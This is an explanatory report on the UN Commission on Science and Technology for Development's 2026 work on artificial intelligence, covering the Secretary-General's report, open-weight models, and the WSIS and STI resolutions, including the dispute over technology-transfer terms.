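# The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development on AI and development

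## What is the Commission, and how did AI reach its agenda?

The United Nations Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) is a body of 43 governments that meets in Geneva for one week a year. It advises the UN on science, technology and innovation (STI) and what they can do for developing countries. It is a subsidiary body of the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), which elects its members and adopts or declines its draft resolutions. Each year the Commission picks a priority theme to study and debate, and for 2026 it picked artificial intelligence.

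### Origins, members and mandate

ECOSOC set up the Commission in 1992, during a wider restructuring of the UN's economic and social work. It first met in New York in April 1993. That July, UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) took over as its secretariat, and the Commission has met in Geneva ever since, according to UNCTAD's *Mandate and Institutional Background*.

UNCTAD's staff prepare the Commission's meetings, write the background papers and draft the reports that go out under the Secretary-General's name. Governments negotiate and adopt the resolutions. A recommendation in a report is therefore advice from UNCTAD's staff, and governments have endorsed it only if they include it in a resolution.

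Members serve four-year terms, and ECOSOC allocates the seats by region: eleven for Africa, ten for Western Europe and other states (including the United States, Canada and Australia), nine for Asia and the Pacific, eight for Latin America and the Caribbean, and five for Eastern Europe. Of the 43 terms, 23 end on 31 December 2026. UNCTAD lists the members that ECOSOC elected in April and July 2026 to fill these seats. China and India kept their seats by acclamation. Australia, France, Israel, Türkiye and the United Kingdom won the Western group's five open seats in a secret ballot. The United States and Canada, whose terms are ending, are not on the list. From January 2027, the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, will therefore have no vote in the Commission. States without a seat can still speak as observers, as South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Kenya did in the AI debate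 of April 2026.

The Commission's second job came from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit on spreading the benefits of information and communications technology. The summit met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, and produced a long list of commitments grouped under "action lines". In resolution 2006/46, ECOSOC (2006) gave the Commission the task of reviewing progress on these commitments across the UN system, sharing what had worked and what had not, and recommending next steps. The same resolution added ten seats and kept the original science and technology mandate. It also opened the Commission's discussions to companies and civil society groups, on the condition that the body stay intergovernmental. Because it has both mandates, the Commission now sends ECOSOC two draft resolutions, one on WSIS and one on STI for development.

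Both texts refer repeatedly to the digital divide. The Commission uses the phrase to mean disparities in internet access, according to *Commission on Science and Technology for Development* by Digital Watch, an online observatory of digital policy. Access has grown a great deal since the summit. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, told the Commission's 2025 session that 12.4 per cent of people had internet access in 2003 and 68 per cent in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Summary of the discussions* (2025). Some 2.6 billion people were still offline.

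Governments have since broadened the term. ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made* (2026), the latest WSIS resolution, uses the plural "digital divides" and includes gaps in the use and development of technologies such as AI. These gaps are much harder to close. A country can have cheap broadband everywhere and still lack the computing power, data and engineers to build or adapt an AI system.

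The Commission's newest responsibilities come from the Global Digital Compact, a framework for digital cooperation, including on AI and data, that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Compact put the Commission in charge of a working group on data governance, and ECOSOC has since affirmed that the Commission also has a role in reviewing how governments and UN agencies carry out the Compact.

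### One cycle, from April 2025 to July 2026

The Commission begins work on each year's theme at the end of the previous year's session. On 11 April 2025, in the closing plenary of the twenty-eighth session, members chose "Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence" as the theme for 2026, according to the Commission's report to ECOSOC (CSTD, 2025).

The secretariat then wrote an issues paper, a background study for experts and delegates. Seventeen governments and nine UN bodies sent in material for UNCTAD's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025). The contributors included China, Brazil, Japan and Switzerland, but not the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. So the examples available to the secretariat came largely from countries that adopt and adapt AI, with China the obvious exception.

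The intersessional panel, where experts and governments prepare the theme between annual sessions, met next, in Geneva on 17 November 2025. It was open to states, international organisations, companies and accredited civil society groups. Digital Watch's *Inter-sessional Panel of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (2025) lists a morning programme on AI, with a briefing from UNCTAD, a keynote by Ritu Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University, responses from the International Labour Organization, Beijing Normal University and ETH Zurich, and then questions. The afternoon covered WSIS and data governance.

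The secretariat drew on the issues paper, the panel's findings and the contributions to draft the report of the Secretary-General, the UN's *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), dated 9 February. Delegates had this report before them when the twenty-ninth session opened on 20 April, and they debated AI that day. They negotiated the two draft resolutions in informal consultations, with two Vice-Chairs steering each text, and the Commission adopted both on 24 April, as set out in CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026). At the same closing meeting, the members chose data governance as the theme for 2027.

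ECOSOC took the last step on 21 July 2026. The Commission's Chair, Zhang Xian of China, introduced the report in a recorded video, no delegation asked to speak, and the Council adopted both resolutions without a vote (UN, 2026). The main negotiations take place earlier, in April, and do not always end in agreement. In April 2025 both drafts went to a vote and passed by 33 to 1, and the United States explained its vote.

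Fifteen months passed between the choice of AI as a theme and ECOSOC's decision. Anything the Commission concludes about a particular AI system will probably be out of date by the time the Council acts. The timetable better suits questions whose answers change slowly, such as which countries have reliable electricity, usable data and trained people. Part of the cycle will slow further from 2028, when the Commission will start revisiting the WSIS resolution only every second year, while still reviewing progress annually.

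### What the resolutions oblige anyone to do

The resolutions do not oblige governments to act. In ECOSOC's STI resolution, *Science, technology and innovation for development* (2026), the Council "recommends the following for consideration". It encourages governments to take the Commission's findings into account and "to consider taking" a list of actions, so a government can follow the text and still decide against them. Reporting back is also by invitation.

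ECOSOC uses firmer language when it addresses the UN itself. In the WSIS resolution it "requests" a progress report from the Secretary-General every two years, "calls" for an annual road map from the UN agencies that work on digital matters, and "decides" when the Commission will next review the text. Such instructions produce reports, briefings and meetings, but not necessarily funding. When the General Assembly asked the Commission in September 2025 to keep studying rapid technological change, it said the work should stay within existing resources.

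Diplomats spend days arguing over non-binding phrases partly because the phrases last. Whole clauses of the 2025 STI draft reappear almost word for word in the 2026 resolution. The Commission's members have agreed to use each year's text as the starting point for the next, so a government that accepts a phrase will probably see it again.

### From one technology among many to a theme of its own

AI reached the Commission's agenda through a broader concern about rapid technological change. In 2017 Mexico organised a group of countries interested in what it called exponential technological change, and that October it submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly (UN, 2018). The Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 72/242, acknowledging that the effects of rapid technological change on sustainable development "are not fully understood", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *Impact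 of rapid technological change* (2017). The Assembly asked the Commission to examine how such change would affect the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 targets for 2030 that UN members had agreed in 2015. It repeated the request in 2018 in resolution 73/17, this time asking the Commission to coordinate with the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, another UN channel for science and technology. The Assembly has continued to adopt resolutions on the subject, most recently *Impact of rapid technological change* (2025), by 157 votes to 2 with one abstention.

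The Commission first treated AI as one technology among many. In the UN's *The impact of rapid technological change on sustainable development* (2019), the secretariat declined to define rapid technological change and instead listed a dozen kinds of technology, including blockchain, 3D printing, drones and renewable energy. AI appeared mostly in examples of possible benefits. Latvian doctors were using it to tailor treatment for advanced melanoma, and machine learning could predict the output of wind farms or estimate household consumption from satellite images. The secretariat cautioned that algorithms used for these consumption estimates can become inaccurate because they are trained on past conditions, so a country that relies on them needs people who can tell when the results are misleading.

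A year later the Commission narrowed its focus to AI, big data and robotics, and the tone darkened. The UN's *Harnessing rapid technological change for inclusive and sustainable development* (2020) is the earlier report with the most to offer on AI. Its central finding was that most recent national strategies on AI and related technologies aimed at making industry more competitive and neglected the Sustainable Development Goals. The secretariat went on to describe several ways in which AI could widen inequality:

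- **Jobs.** Some studies put almost half of all jobs in Europe and the United States at risk of automation in the coming decades, while others put the average below 10 per cent. The secretariat did not choose between them, which left governments with very little to plan on.
- **Market power.** AI services and other platforms gain from scale. More users bring more data, which helps the leading firm stay ahead.
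- **Bias.** One recruitment system had learned from a company's past hiring to mark down women's CVs, though nobody had programmed it to.
- **Access.** Fixed broadband cost about 54 per cent of average income in the least developed countries, against 1.4 per cent in developed ones.

Much of this anticipates the later argument about an "AI divide", the gap between and within countries in the ability to use, adapt and build AI. But in 2020 the main access problem was still getting people online, and computing power for training AI models was not yet the issue it is now.

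AI then became a secondary topic again. The Commission took up blockchain in 2021. Its 2022 theme was Industry 4.0, the use of connected digital technology in manufacturing. Digital Watch lists AI under that theme alongside big data, robotics and the internet of things, all of which the Commission calls "frontier technologies". Water, sanitation and cleaner production followed in 2023. The 2024 theme, data for development, brought the Commission closer to AI again, since AI systems learn from data. The two themes for 2025 were technology foresight and assessment, and diversifying economies in a world of accelerated digitalisation, which concerned the move from growth through manufactured exports to growth led by technology.

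Neither of the Commission's 2025 themes was about AI, but delegates discussed it throughout that April's session. UNCTAD's Secretary-General presented the organisation's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, which was devoted to AI. She told delegates that the AI industry could be worth $4.8 trillion by 2033, that the gains were going to a few countries and large companies, and that many developing countries lacked the infrastructure, data and skills to share in them. She warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Several delegates wanted a stronger Commission in which governments could take key decisions on digital policy, including AI.

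The members chose AI as a theme at the end of that week. Their official report gives no reasons. *Report of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development* (Kah, 2025), the outgoing Chair's briefing to ECOSOC, explains that new UN word limits had left room only for decisions. The week's discussion probably had some influence on the choice of AI, though.

The Commission normally took two themes a year, and it had at first paired AI with a theme on national innovation systems. An early notice of the November panel, eTrade for all's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 2025-2026 Inter-sessional Panel* (2025), listed both. The formal notification, UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development Intersessional panel* (2025), left out the second theme, and the April 2026 session took up AI alone.

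## What did the Secretary-General's 2026 report advise on AI?

The report, which UNCTAD's secretariat wrote and delegates debated in April 2026, is narrower than its title suggests. It focuses on AI in research and development (R&D) and how developing countries should change their innovation policy in response. It barely covers chatbots in schools, automated welfare decisions or job losses. The secretariat advises making policy more adaptive and collaborative, and paying closer attention to ethics and data.

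### How AI changes research, and why policy should follow

In the UN report, the secretariat divides R&D into four stages: identifying a problem (conceptualisation), building basic knowledge about it (research), turning that knowledge into a prototype (development) and bringing a product or service to market (deployment). AI can help at all four. It can gather and sort data, including scientific literature, and find patterns in it. It can also suggest hypotheses and simulate experiments that would be slow, costly or risky to run. The secretariat's examples come from drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

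The report also lists the risks of using AI in science. Training data may be poor, and scientists often cannot see how a system reached its answer. Other teams cannot repeat a result if the data or code behind it is proprietary. AI makes scientific fraud easier and puts private data at risk. It may also leave researchers less skilled, because a young scientist who relies on AI from the start may never learn enough to catch its mistakes. This loss of skill seems especially serious for countries with few senior scientists to train the next generation.

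The main argument for changing policy is that innovation is getting faster. After the Second World War, governments assumed that basic research would eventually lead to products and growth. Many developing countries invested in science on that assumption, but the growth did not follow. Policymakers came to see innovation as a process with constant feedback, and since the early 2010s some have tried to steer it towards social and environmental goals. AI speeds up innovation again, so a new rule may be obsolete before it takes full effect.

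The secretariat's main example of faster rule-making is the regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a new product under supervision for a trial period without applying all the usual rules. The regulator collects data and feedback, looks for risks and revises the rules before the product spreads. Brazil's data protection authority runs a sandbox for AI-related technologies, and Kenya has one for information and communications technology in general.

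The clearest example of collaboration is Türkiye's research council, which funds AI projects for particular industries. A company can apply only if it brings in at least one other company and a research lab or public research centre. On data, the secretariat cites the Republic of Korea's "data dam", which combines large data sets for AI with quality guidelines and reforms to privacy and security rules.

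The secretariat describes what governments have set up but reports no results for any of these examples. It doesn't say how many companies have used either sandbox, or whether Brazil or Kenya changed any rules because of a trial. A minister considering whether to copy the sandboxes would need to know both.

### Fourteen recommendations

The report ends with eight recommendations to developing countries and six to the "international community". This term covers donors, UN bodies and other governments, and does not specify which of them should do what.

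| Subject | Developing countries should | The international community may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and law | Write a national strategy that makes AI part of STI policy; use flexible tools such as sandboxes; adapt intellectual property law to AI; use AI to inform policymaking | Helping countries put open science into their national strategies; promoting openness in trade and intellectual property policy; training policymakers and helping them choose priority sectors |
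| Research and skills | Fund research across disciplines and set up AI research centres; train specialists and educate the public | Connecting open science platforms and giving researchers from developing countries access to them; expanding support for capacity-building |
| Ethics and data | Adopt ethical frameworks in line with global standards; produce large, varied data sets while enforcing privacy rules | Bringing ethical guidelines for AI in research closer together |

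On intellectual property, the report advises governments to decide who counts as the inventor when AI helped make an invention, what an applicant must disclose, and how the law should treat the data used to train AI systems. China and India have issued guidelines on such questions, and Pakistan has covered intellectual property in its AI strategy.

None of the eight recommendations to developing countries concerns electricity, internet connections or computing power. This is strange because, according to eTrade for all, UNCTAD named infrastructure, data and skills as the three "key leverage points" for developing countries in its 2025 report on AI. The 2026 recommendations to developing countries cover data and skills in some detail, but infrastructure appears only in the international recommendations, as one of several resources that foreign partners should make available to researchers.

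The February 2026 recommendations do not mention UNCTAD's more ambitious proposal from October 2025, a "global shared digital facility" to give countries fair access to AI infrastructure.

### Open data, TRIPS and donors' tools

The recommendation on trade and intellectual property is the most demanding. Each of its four parts would require someone to give up some control over data or technology.

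The first part is open licensing of AI data sets, which lets anyone use and share them without negotiating with the owner. A Kenyan team could then train a crop disease model on images that a foreign institute collected. Companies have little reason to license their data openly, since exclusive data often sets them apart from competitors. The second part, public access to publicly funded research, is easier because governments can make it a condition of their grants.

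The third part concerns the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which the secretariat wants used to promote open standards and data sharing. This World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement sets the minimum protection that members must give to patents, copyright and trade secrets. Its main purpose is to protect owners, so a provision on sharing would work against that purpose. Adding one would also be slow, because WTO members normally decide by consensus. The only amendment to TRIPS so far, on exports of generic medicines, took from 2005 to 2017 to enter into force. The secretariat offers no draft wording and does not say whether it wants an amendment or a less formal measure.

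Finally, the secretariat advises donor countries to "fulfil and expand commitments" by sharing open-source AI tools and data sets. It does not name the commitments, but they may include Article 66.2 of TRIPS, which obliges developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries. Sharing software costs a donor little, but companies own most of the leading AI systems, so governments cannot give those away.

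The secretariat acknowledges that spreading knowledge can conflict with protecting creators' rights. It suggests compromises such as patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together. But it also calls for a shift "from proprietary control towards shared innovation ecosystems", which goes well beyond what most owners of AI technology would accept.

### Governance as a question of who takes part

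The report treats AI governance largely as a matter of inclusion. Its main criticism is that developed countries have shaped most of the rules so far, which has left gaps in policy and research on how AI affects other countries. The secretariat encourages developing countries to learn from the older frameworks but write their own. It also finds existing ethical principles fragmented, unevenly enforced and often only aspirational. To address this, it recommends that countries coordinate more closely, including through the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI governance.

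The only source for the complaint about developed countries is UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), which the secretariat cites five times in all. The secretariat is therefore relying on its own organisation's earlier work. CADE's *UNCTAD report urges inclusive AI development to avoid global divide*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, gives the main figures:

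- 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, have no representation in global discussions on AI governance.
- Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.
- 100 companies, mostly based in the United States and China, account for 40 per cent of corporate R&D spending. CADE describes this as spending on AI, but UNCTAD's figure covers corporate R&D of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

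The figure of 118 comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group. The group checked which countries had joined each of seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

The 118 countries were absent from seven selected initiatives, several of which were open only to members of a group such as the G7 or the G20. This does not show that they have had no say in AI governance. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The imbalance is real, but it would be more accurate to say that these countries were absent from the groups where rich countries met than that they were absent from global governance.

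The forecast that the AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033 comes from the same 2025 report. UNCTAD repeated it in its April 2026 opening statement, *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, and put the market at $189 billion in 2023, which implies growth of about 38 per cent a year. The forecast is of sales and does not by itself show which countries will gain.

### What panellists and governments said

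CSTD's *Programme* (2025) scheduled less than three hours for AI at the November 2025 intersessional panel. In his opening speech, *UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development*, UNCTAD's deputy head Moreno (2025) went a little further than the Secretary-General's 2026 report. He wanted innovation policy to guide AI's development as well as adapt to it.

The panellists broadly agreed with the secretariat, but two of them added points that matter for judging its advice. In *AI, Data Analytics, and STI*, Agarwal reported some measured results, which the secretariat's examples lack. In a maternal health pilot that began in June 2022, an AI system was about 17 per cent more accurate than the previous model at predicting high-risk conditions and cut help-desk staff's workload by about 12 per cent. But Agarwal also said that data, resources and talent limit what developing countries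 can do, and warned that "openness increases the risk of misuse".

Ayisha Piotti, who heads the AI Policy Summit at ETH Zurich, made the sharpest comments. Piotti (2025) praised the secretariat's issues paper but wanted capacity-building added to its policy framework alongside the four proposed shifts. She said each country has to choose what to do first because resources are finite. She also had doubts about using AI to monitor policy, and asked how far a government should hand such sensitive work to foreign providers. She was more specific than the secretariat on safety, and suggested that governments could require companies to take part in red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system behave dangerously so that developers can fix the fault.

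Some of this matches the February report, in which the secretariat advises governments to consider trade-offs and capacity limits when setting priorities, and to decide carefully which policy tasks to delegate to AI. The report does not mention red-teaming.

The International Labour Organization's panellist, Caroline Fredrickson, discussed a use of AI outside the laboratory. Her slides, which UNCTAD published, describe a machine-learning tool that helps Albania's labour inspectors predict where they will find violations. This kind of modest public-sector use may be more relevant to many governments than AI for scientific discovery.

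Much less is on record about the debate of 20 April 2026. CSTD's official report lists the speakers but not what they said. Twelve governments spoke, including China, the United Kingdom, Cuba, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The United States is not on the list. The three expert panellists were Amir Lebdioui of Oxford University, Alice Abreu of the Commission's Gender Advisory Board and Kenny Shui of the Our Hong Kong Foundation.

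In the first of the Chair's two later summaries, a May statement to a UN forum in New York, CSTD (2026) reported that speakers had raised the concentration of technological power and stressed that AI "is not a neutral technology". They wanted more investment in infrastructure, skills and local innovation. In the second, a July briefing to ECOSOC, Zhang (2026) said that participants feared AI would deepen existing divides in science and technology, and that the Commission had therefore tied AI governance to capacity-building and access to infrastructure. Delegates thus put more weight on infrastructure than the secretariat had in its recommendations to them.

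Neither summary mentions any disagreement, but Chair's summaries normally do not, so there may have been some. Four days later Brazil recorded its objection to the draft STI resolution's wording on technology transfer.

### Costs, priorities and severe risks

The secretariat does not cost or rank the fourteen recommendations, and it sets no targets or deadlines. A small, poor country would get the same list of eight as Brazil or India, with no guidance on whether to start with a research centre, a sandbox or a new patent law. Piotti's point about finite resources still applies. UNCTAD recommends help with choosing priority sectors, but that is different from deciding which policies to fund first.

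The Secretary-General had issued information on funding seven months earlier, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), but the secretariat does not cite it.

The report gives very little space to severe risks. It warns in one sentence that AI could help people without expertise misuse advanced technologies, for example to create biological hazards. Its recommendations address this only through a general call for safeguards against "bias or misuse". The report does not discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems.

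The secretariat advises governments to test new AI products, open up their data and use open models. Governments that follow this advice will have to manage the risks that come with it, and the report gives them almost no help. A fair defence is that the Commission's job is development and other bodies deal with security. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI, for example, made security part of one of the seven domains in its first assessment, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

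The report's picture of AI in science also became outdated quickly. Most of the studies behind it date from 2021 to 2024, including a 2023 survey of researchers and papers from the same year on materials and weather forecasting. In those studies, AI is mainly a specialised tool that speeds up parts of a scientist's work. By late 2026, general-purpose models were doing much more of the work themselves. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its internal models had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that overturned a central assumption of computer science. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) described general-purpose models designing new proteins. In lab tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, although specialised models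 had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.

These advances strengthen the secretariat's case for adaptive policy and make its concern about deskilling more pressing. They also make a single sentence on biological misuse look inadequate. Access to the strongest models now matters much more for developing countries than it did when most of those studies came out.

### The case for open models

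The secretariat proposes openness as a way to widen access to AI. Anyone can download, run and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the developer decides who may use it and at what price. The secretariat argues that open models lower the financial and technical barriers for developing countries and let universities experiment. A university can adapt an open model to a local language, keep patient records on its own machines and continue working if a foreign company withdraws its service.

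The secretariat cites an OECD estimate that about 55 per cent of available AI models were open-weight in April 2025 as evidence that AI is becoming more open. A count of models is weak evidence, since thousands of mediocre ones would not make up for lacking access to a good one. The secretariat adds that open models had improved significantly, but does not quantify the gap between them and closed models.

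More recent figures support the report's case better than its own figures do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A three-month delay hardly matters to a health ministry or an agricultural institute. The comparison leaves out models that companies have built but not released, such as the one behind Anthropic's algorithm, so open-weight models are further behind the most advanced models that exist.

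A country that uses open models still depends on others. Someone has to pay for the computers that run a large model, and the secretariat's advice to developing countries does not cover computing power. The supply of open models also depends on whether a few companies, led by Chinese ones, keep releasing their best work. The secretariat lists commercial incentives and geopolitical tensions among the obstacles to openness.

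The third obstacle on its list is security, where the narrow gap between open and closed models is an argument against openness. If a closed model can help an attacker, an open one will probably be able to do the same within months. Epoch AI put the delay for cybersecurity skills at about half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A developer can block a dangerous user of a closed model, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

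In its concept note for the April panel, UNCTAD asked how governments could use open data and open-source projects to spread knowledge, but did not ask when a model might be too dangerous to release. The secretariat is probably right to favour open models for most development purposes. But the countries it advises to use them often have the fewest people to defend a hospital or a power grid against an attacker who has downloaded the same model.

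## What did governments agree on divides, capacity and technology transfer?

In April 2026 governments agreed that many countries lack the means to use and build AI. They encouraged partnerships to give those countries access to open models, training data and computing power, but did not say who should provide or pay for them. They left out the secretariat's proposal on TRIPS, and Brazil objected to the terms for technology transfer between countries.

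ECOSOC adopted the two drafts in July, unchanged and without a vote. The WSIS text became resolution 2026/13 and the STI text became resolution 2026/14. In the UN's automatic transcript, the presiding officer appears to "call the vote" on the WSIS text, but this is probably a transcription error, since no count follows and the Council adopts the text with "no objection".

### Where the AI text sits

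The Commission debated AI under its agenda item on science and technology, but almost all of the results are in the WSIS resolution, not the STI resolution. Seven of the WSIS resolution's 77 numbered paragraphs mention AI.

In two of these paragraphs, ECOSOC says that many developing countries still lack affordable internet access, while others are far from having the capacity to develop digital technologies such as AI and benefit from them. In other paragraphs, it praises UNESCO's work on AI, counts open AI models among "digital public goods", notes that developing countries need more help with AI skills, and welcomes the UN's new AI bodies.

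Paragraph 24, the most substantive, encourages international partnerships to run training programmes, help countries train AI models and increase access to open models, open training data and "compute", the processing power that AI systems need. It also encourages governments to use existing UN channels to build skills in high-performance computing. Governments had already accepted very similar wording in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The paragraph specifies no partner, sum or date, so a university without a supercomputer will benefit only if someone offers support.

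Paragraph 25 is more pointed, recognising that a fair share in the digital economy depends on efforts to reduce "concentrations of technological capacity and market power". It does not name AI, though AI is an obvious case. It also does not say who should make these efforts, or whether they should involve competition law, public investment or something else. This does not seem to have worried American business. USCIB (2026), a US business association that attended the session, reported that the resolution repeated much of the General Assembly's WSIS review of December 2025, and that this was in line with USCIB's objectives.

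The STI resolution contains much less about AI. Three paragraphs of its preamble, which gives the reasons for the resolution, mention the subject. In them, ECOSOC welcomes the Commission's AI theme and stresses "ethical, safe and inclusive" development, calls for responsible use of AI and other emerging technologies, and acknowledges AI's growing impact on the environment. In the operative part, which contains the requests, the words "artificial intelligence" appear only in the title of a panel, where ECOSOC thanks the Gender Advisory Board for taking part in it.

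Some operative clauses cover AI without naming it, but they apply equally to other technologies, such as blockchain. They encourage governments to support open-source technology, make policies on "frontier technologies" and study the effects of rapid technological change. None of the operative clauses mentions regulatory sandboxes, national AI strategies or AI research centres, all of which the secretariat had recommended.

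The difference probably comes from how the Commission drafts its texts. Governments reuse most of the STI text every year, and the 2026 resolution recommends that talks on the next one keep "the equilibrium reached in previous years". That makes it hard to add a new subject. But governments had to rework the WSIS text after the December review, which had introduced new wording on AI.

### From the secretariat's advice to the adopted wording

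In its February report, the UN secretariat recommended that the international community give researchers from developing countries access to "infrastructure, data and technical knowledge". It also recommended "knowledge and technology transfer", without making the transfer conditional on the owner's consent.

| Subject | Secretariat's advice | WSIS resolution | STI resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Give researchers access to infrastructure | Encourages partnerships that increase access to compute | Covers digital infrastructure and broadband, but not computing power |
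| AI models and data | Encourage donor countries to share open-source AI tools and data sets | Encourages partnerships that increase access to open models and training data | Encourages support for open-source technology in general |
| Technology transfer | Use it to build scientific and technical capacity | Calls for transfer to developing countries, without conditions | Encourages transfer "on mutually agreed terms and conditions" |
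| Open licensing of AI data sets | Advocate it | Counts open data as a digital public good | No mention |
| Publicly funded research | Advocate rules requiring public access | No mention | Encourages open science in general |
| TRIPS | Advocate provisions on data sharing and open standards | No mention | No mention |

Governments were more specific than the secretariat about computing power. The WSIS resolution mentions it explicitly, while the secretariat's term, "infrastructure", could mean anything from a laboratory to a fibre-optic cable. The improvement probably came more from the Compact than from the February report.

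Governments softened the secretariat's advice on sharing AI models and data. The secretariat had said that donor countries should share them. The resolution refers to partnerships instead, so no particular government is accountable if it shares nothing.

Neither resolution includes the TRIPS proposal or mentions TRIPS, the World Trade Organization or intellectual property. The closest reference is in paragraph 23 of the WSIS text, which refers to "technology ownership, standards and flows" as obstacles for developing countries. CSTD's report on the session does not record whether any government raised the proposal in the informal consultations, so governments may have rejected it or never discussed it. Only WTO members can change TRIPS, but the Commission could have endorsed the proposal.

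Governments partly adopted one of the secretariat's larger ideas, that the world should treat knowledge as a "global public good". The STI resolution uses the same phrase about technologies and scientific knowledge, but the means it sets out are open science and affordable open-source technology, so it relies largely on what owners are already willing to share.

Neither resolution mentions export controls on advanced chips, which can determine whether a country can buy computing power at all. But the WSIS resolution urges states not to apply unilateral economic measures that hold back development and are "not in accordance with international law", and the STI resolution encourages a "non-discriminatory environment" for technological cooperation. A country cut off from chips could cite either clause, though a government that restricts exports will say its controls are lawful.

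### The dispute over "mutually agreed terms"

The STI resolution attaches the phrase "mutually agreed terms" to technology transfer in the preamble, in the advice to governments on cooperation with developing countries, and in the Commission's list of tasks. Brazil reserved its position on all three uses before the Commission adopted the text. A reservation records that a government does not accept the wording, but it does not block the resolution.

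According to CSTD, Brazil objected to two qualifiers, "voluntary" and "mutually agreed". The report does not give Brazil's reasons. The objection to "voluntary" is puzzling because the adopted text never applies that word to technology transfer. The word may have been in an earlier draft, or Brazil may have been stating a general position.

On the same day, the Commission adopted a WSIS text without that qualifier. Paragraph 23 calls on "all stakeholders" to provide resources, capacity-building and "transfer of technology and knowledge" to developing countries. Brazil and Switzerland led the talks on that text, while the Gambia and Estonia led those on the STI text. The difference in leadership may have affected the wording, but there is no record that it did. Neither resolution is binding, so the practical effect is to give each side a recent UN text to quote.

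The general argument against the qualifiers is that if transfer happens only on terms the owner accepts, the owner can refuse or set a price that a poor country cannot pay. Developing countries then endorse a principle that protects the owner without getting a promise of fair terms in return. They may also worry about their legal options. TRIPS lets a government license a patent without the owner's consent under certain conditions, as Brazil did in 2007 for efavirenz, an HIV drug. A country that wants to keep this power has reason to resist UN texts that present all transfer as voluntary.

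The first argument for the qualifiers is that governments cannot hand over what companies own. Firms that fear forced transfer may invest less or keep more of their methods secret. Transfer also tends to fail without the owner's help, because the recipient needs training, maintenance and unwritten know-how as well as the technology.

Governments were arguing over technology transfer long before the Commission took up AI. It was one of the hardest issues in the talks on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025. Target 17.7 of the Sustainable Development Goals is a compromise that calls for the transfer of environmentally sound technologies "on favourable terms", including concessional ones, "as mutually agreed". The STI resolution keeps the condition of mutual agreement but does not mention favourable terms.

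For AI, supporters of the qualifier "mutually agreed" describe more accurately how transfer works. The value of a leading AI system lies mostly in its trained parameters, the skill of its engineers and the chips it runs on. A compulsory patent licence would provide none of these, so deleting the qualifier would not get anyone a closed model. The qualifier matters little for open-weight models, because their developers have already published the terms. But Brazil has a good point about fairness. A reference to favourable terms in a non-binding text would have placed very little burden on technology owners, and developing countries could have cited it when negotiating over prices or access to computing power.

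### Other objections, and the position of the United States

Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from paragraph 9 of the WSIS resolution, which deals with the gender digital divide. The United States made a general statement on the same text, but CSTD's report does not record what it said.

The United States' position in 2025 is better documented. It called for that April's vote on the WSIS draft, which it lost by 33 to 1. According to the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet governance* (2025), this was the first vote in the Commission's twenty years of reviewing the summit's results. The American delegate said the United States would no longer affirm the Sustainable Development Goals "as a matter of course", wanted general references to climate change out of the WSIS process, and could not endorse work that supported certain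 diversity policies. In the passage the Atlantic Council quotes, the delegate did not object to anything about AI.

The 2026 text still refers repeatedly to the goals and to gender, yet the official report records no vote in April. It calls the national statements explanations "of position", the UN's usual term when a text passes without a vote. The United States' reason for not forcing another vote is not on record, and its silence in July is not evidence of support. Paragraph 24 encourages countries to share models and computing power, and no country has more of either than the United States.

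Konstantinos Komaitis argues in the Atlantic Council article that by rejecting the development agenda, Washington is leaving China to lead it. He cites a $20 million contribution to UNCTAD that President Xi Jinping announced in 2024. The article predates the AI resolutions by a year, and one lopsided vote is weak evidence of a lasting shift. But China chaired the 2026 session, and one of the two aid projects that UNCTAD presented there used Chinese technology.

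### What changed from 2025

AI was already part of the subject matter of both resolutions. Digital Watch noted "multiple references" to it in the 2025 WSIS draft, which ECOSOC adopted that July as resolution 2025/18. The companion STI text became resolution 2025/19.

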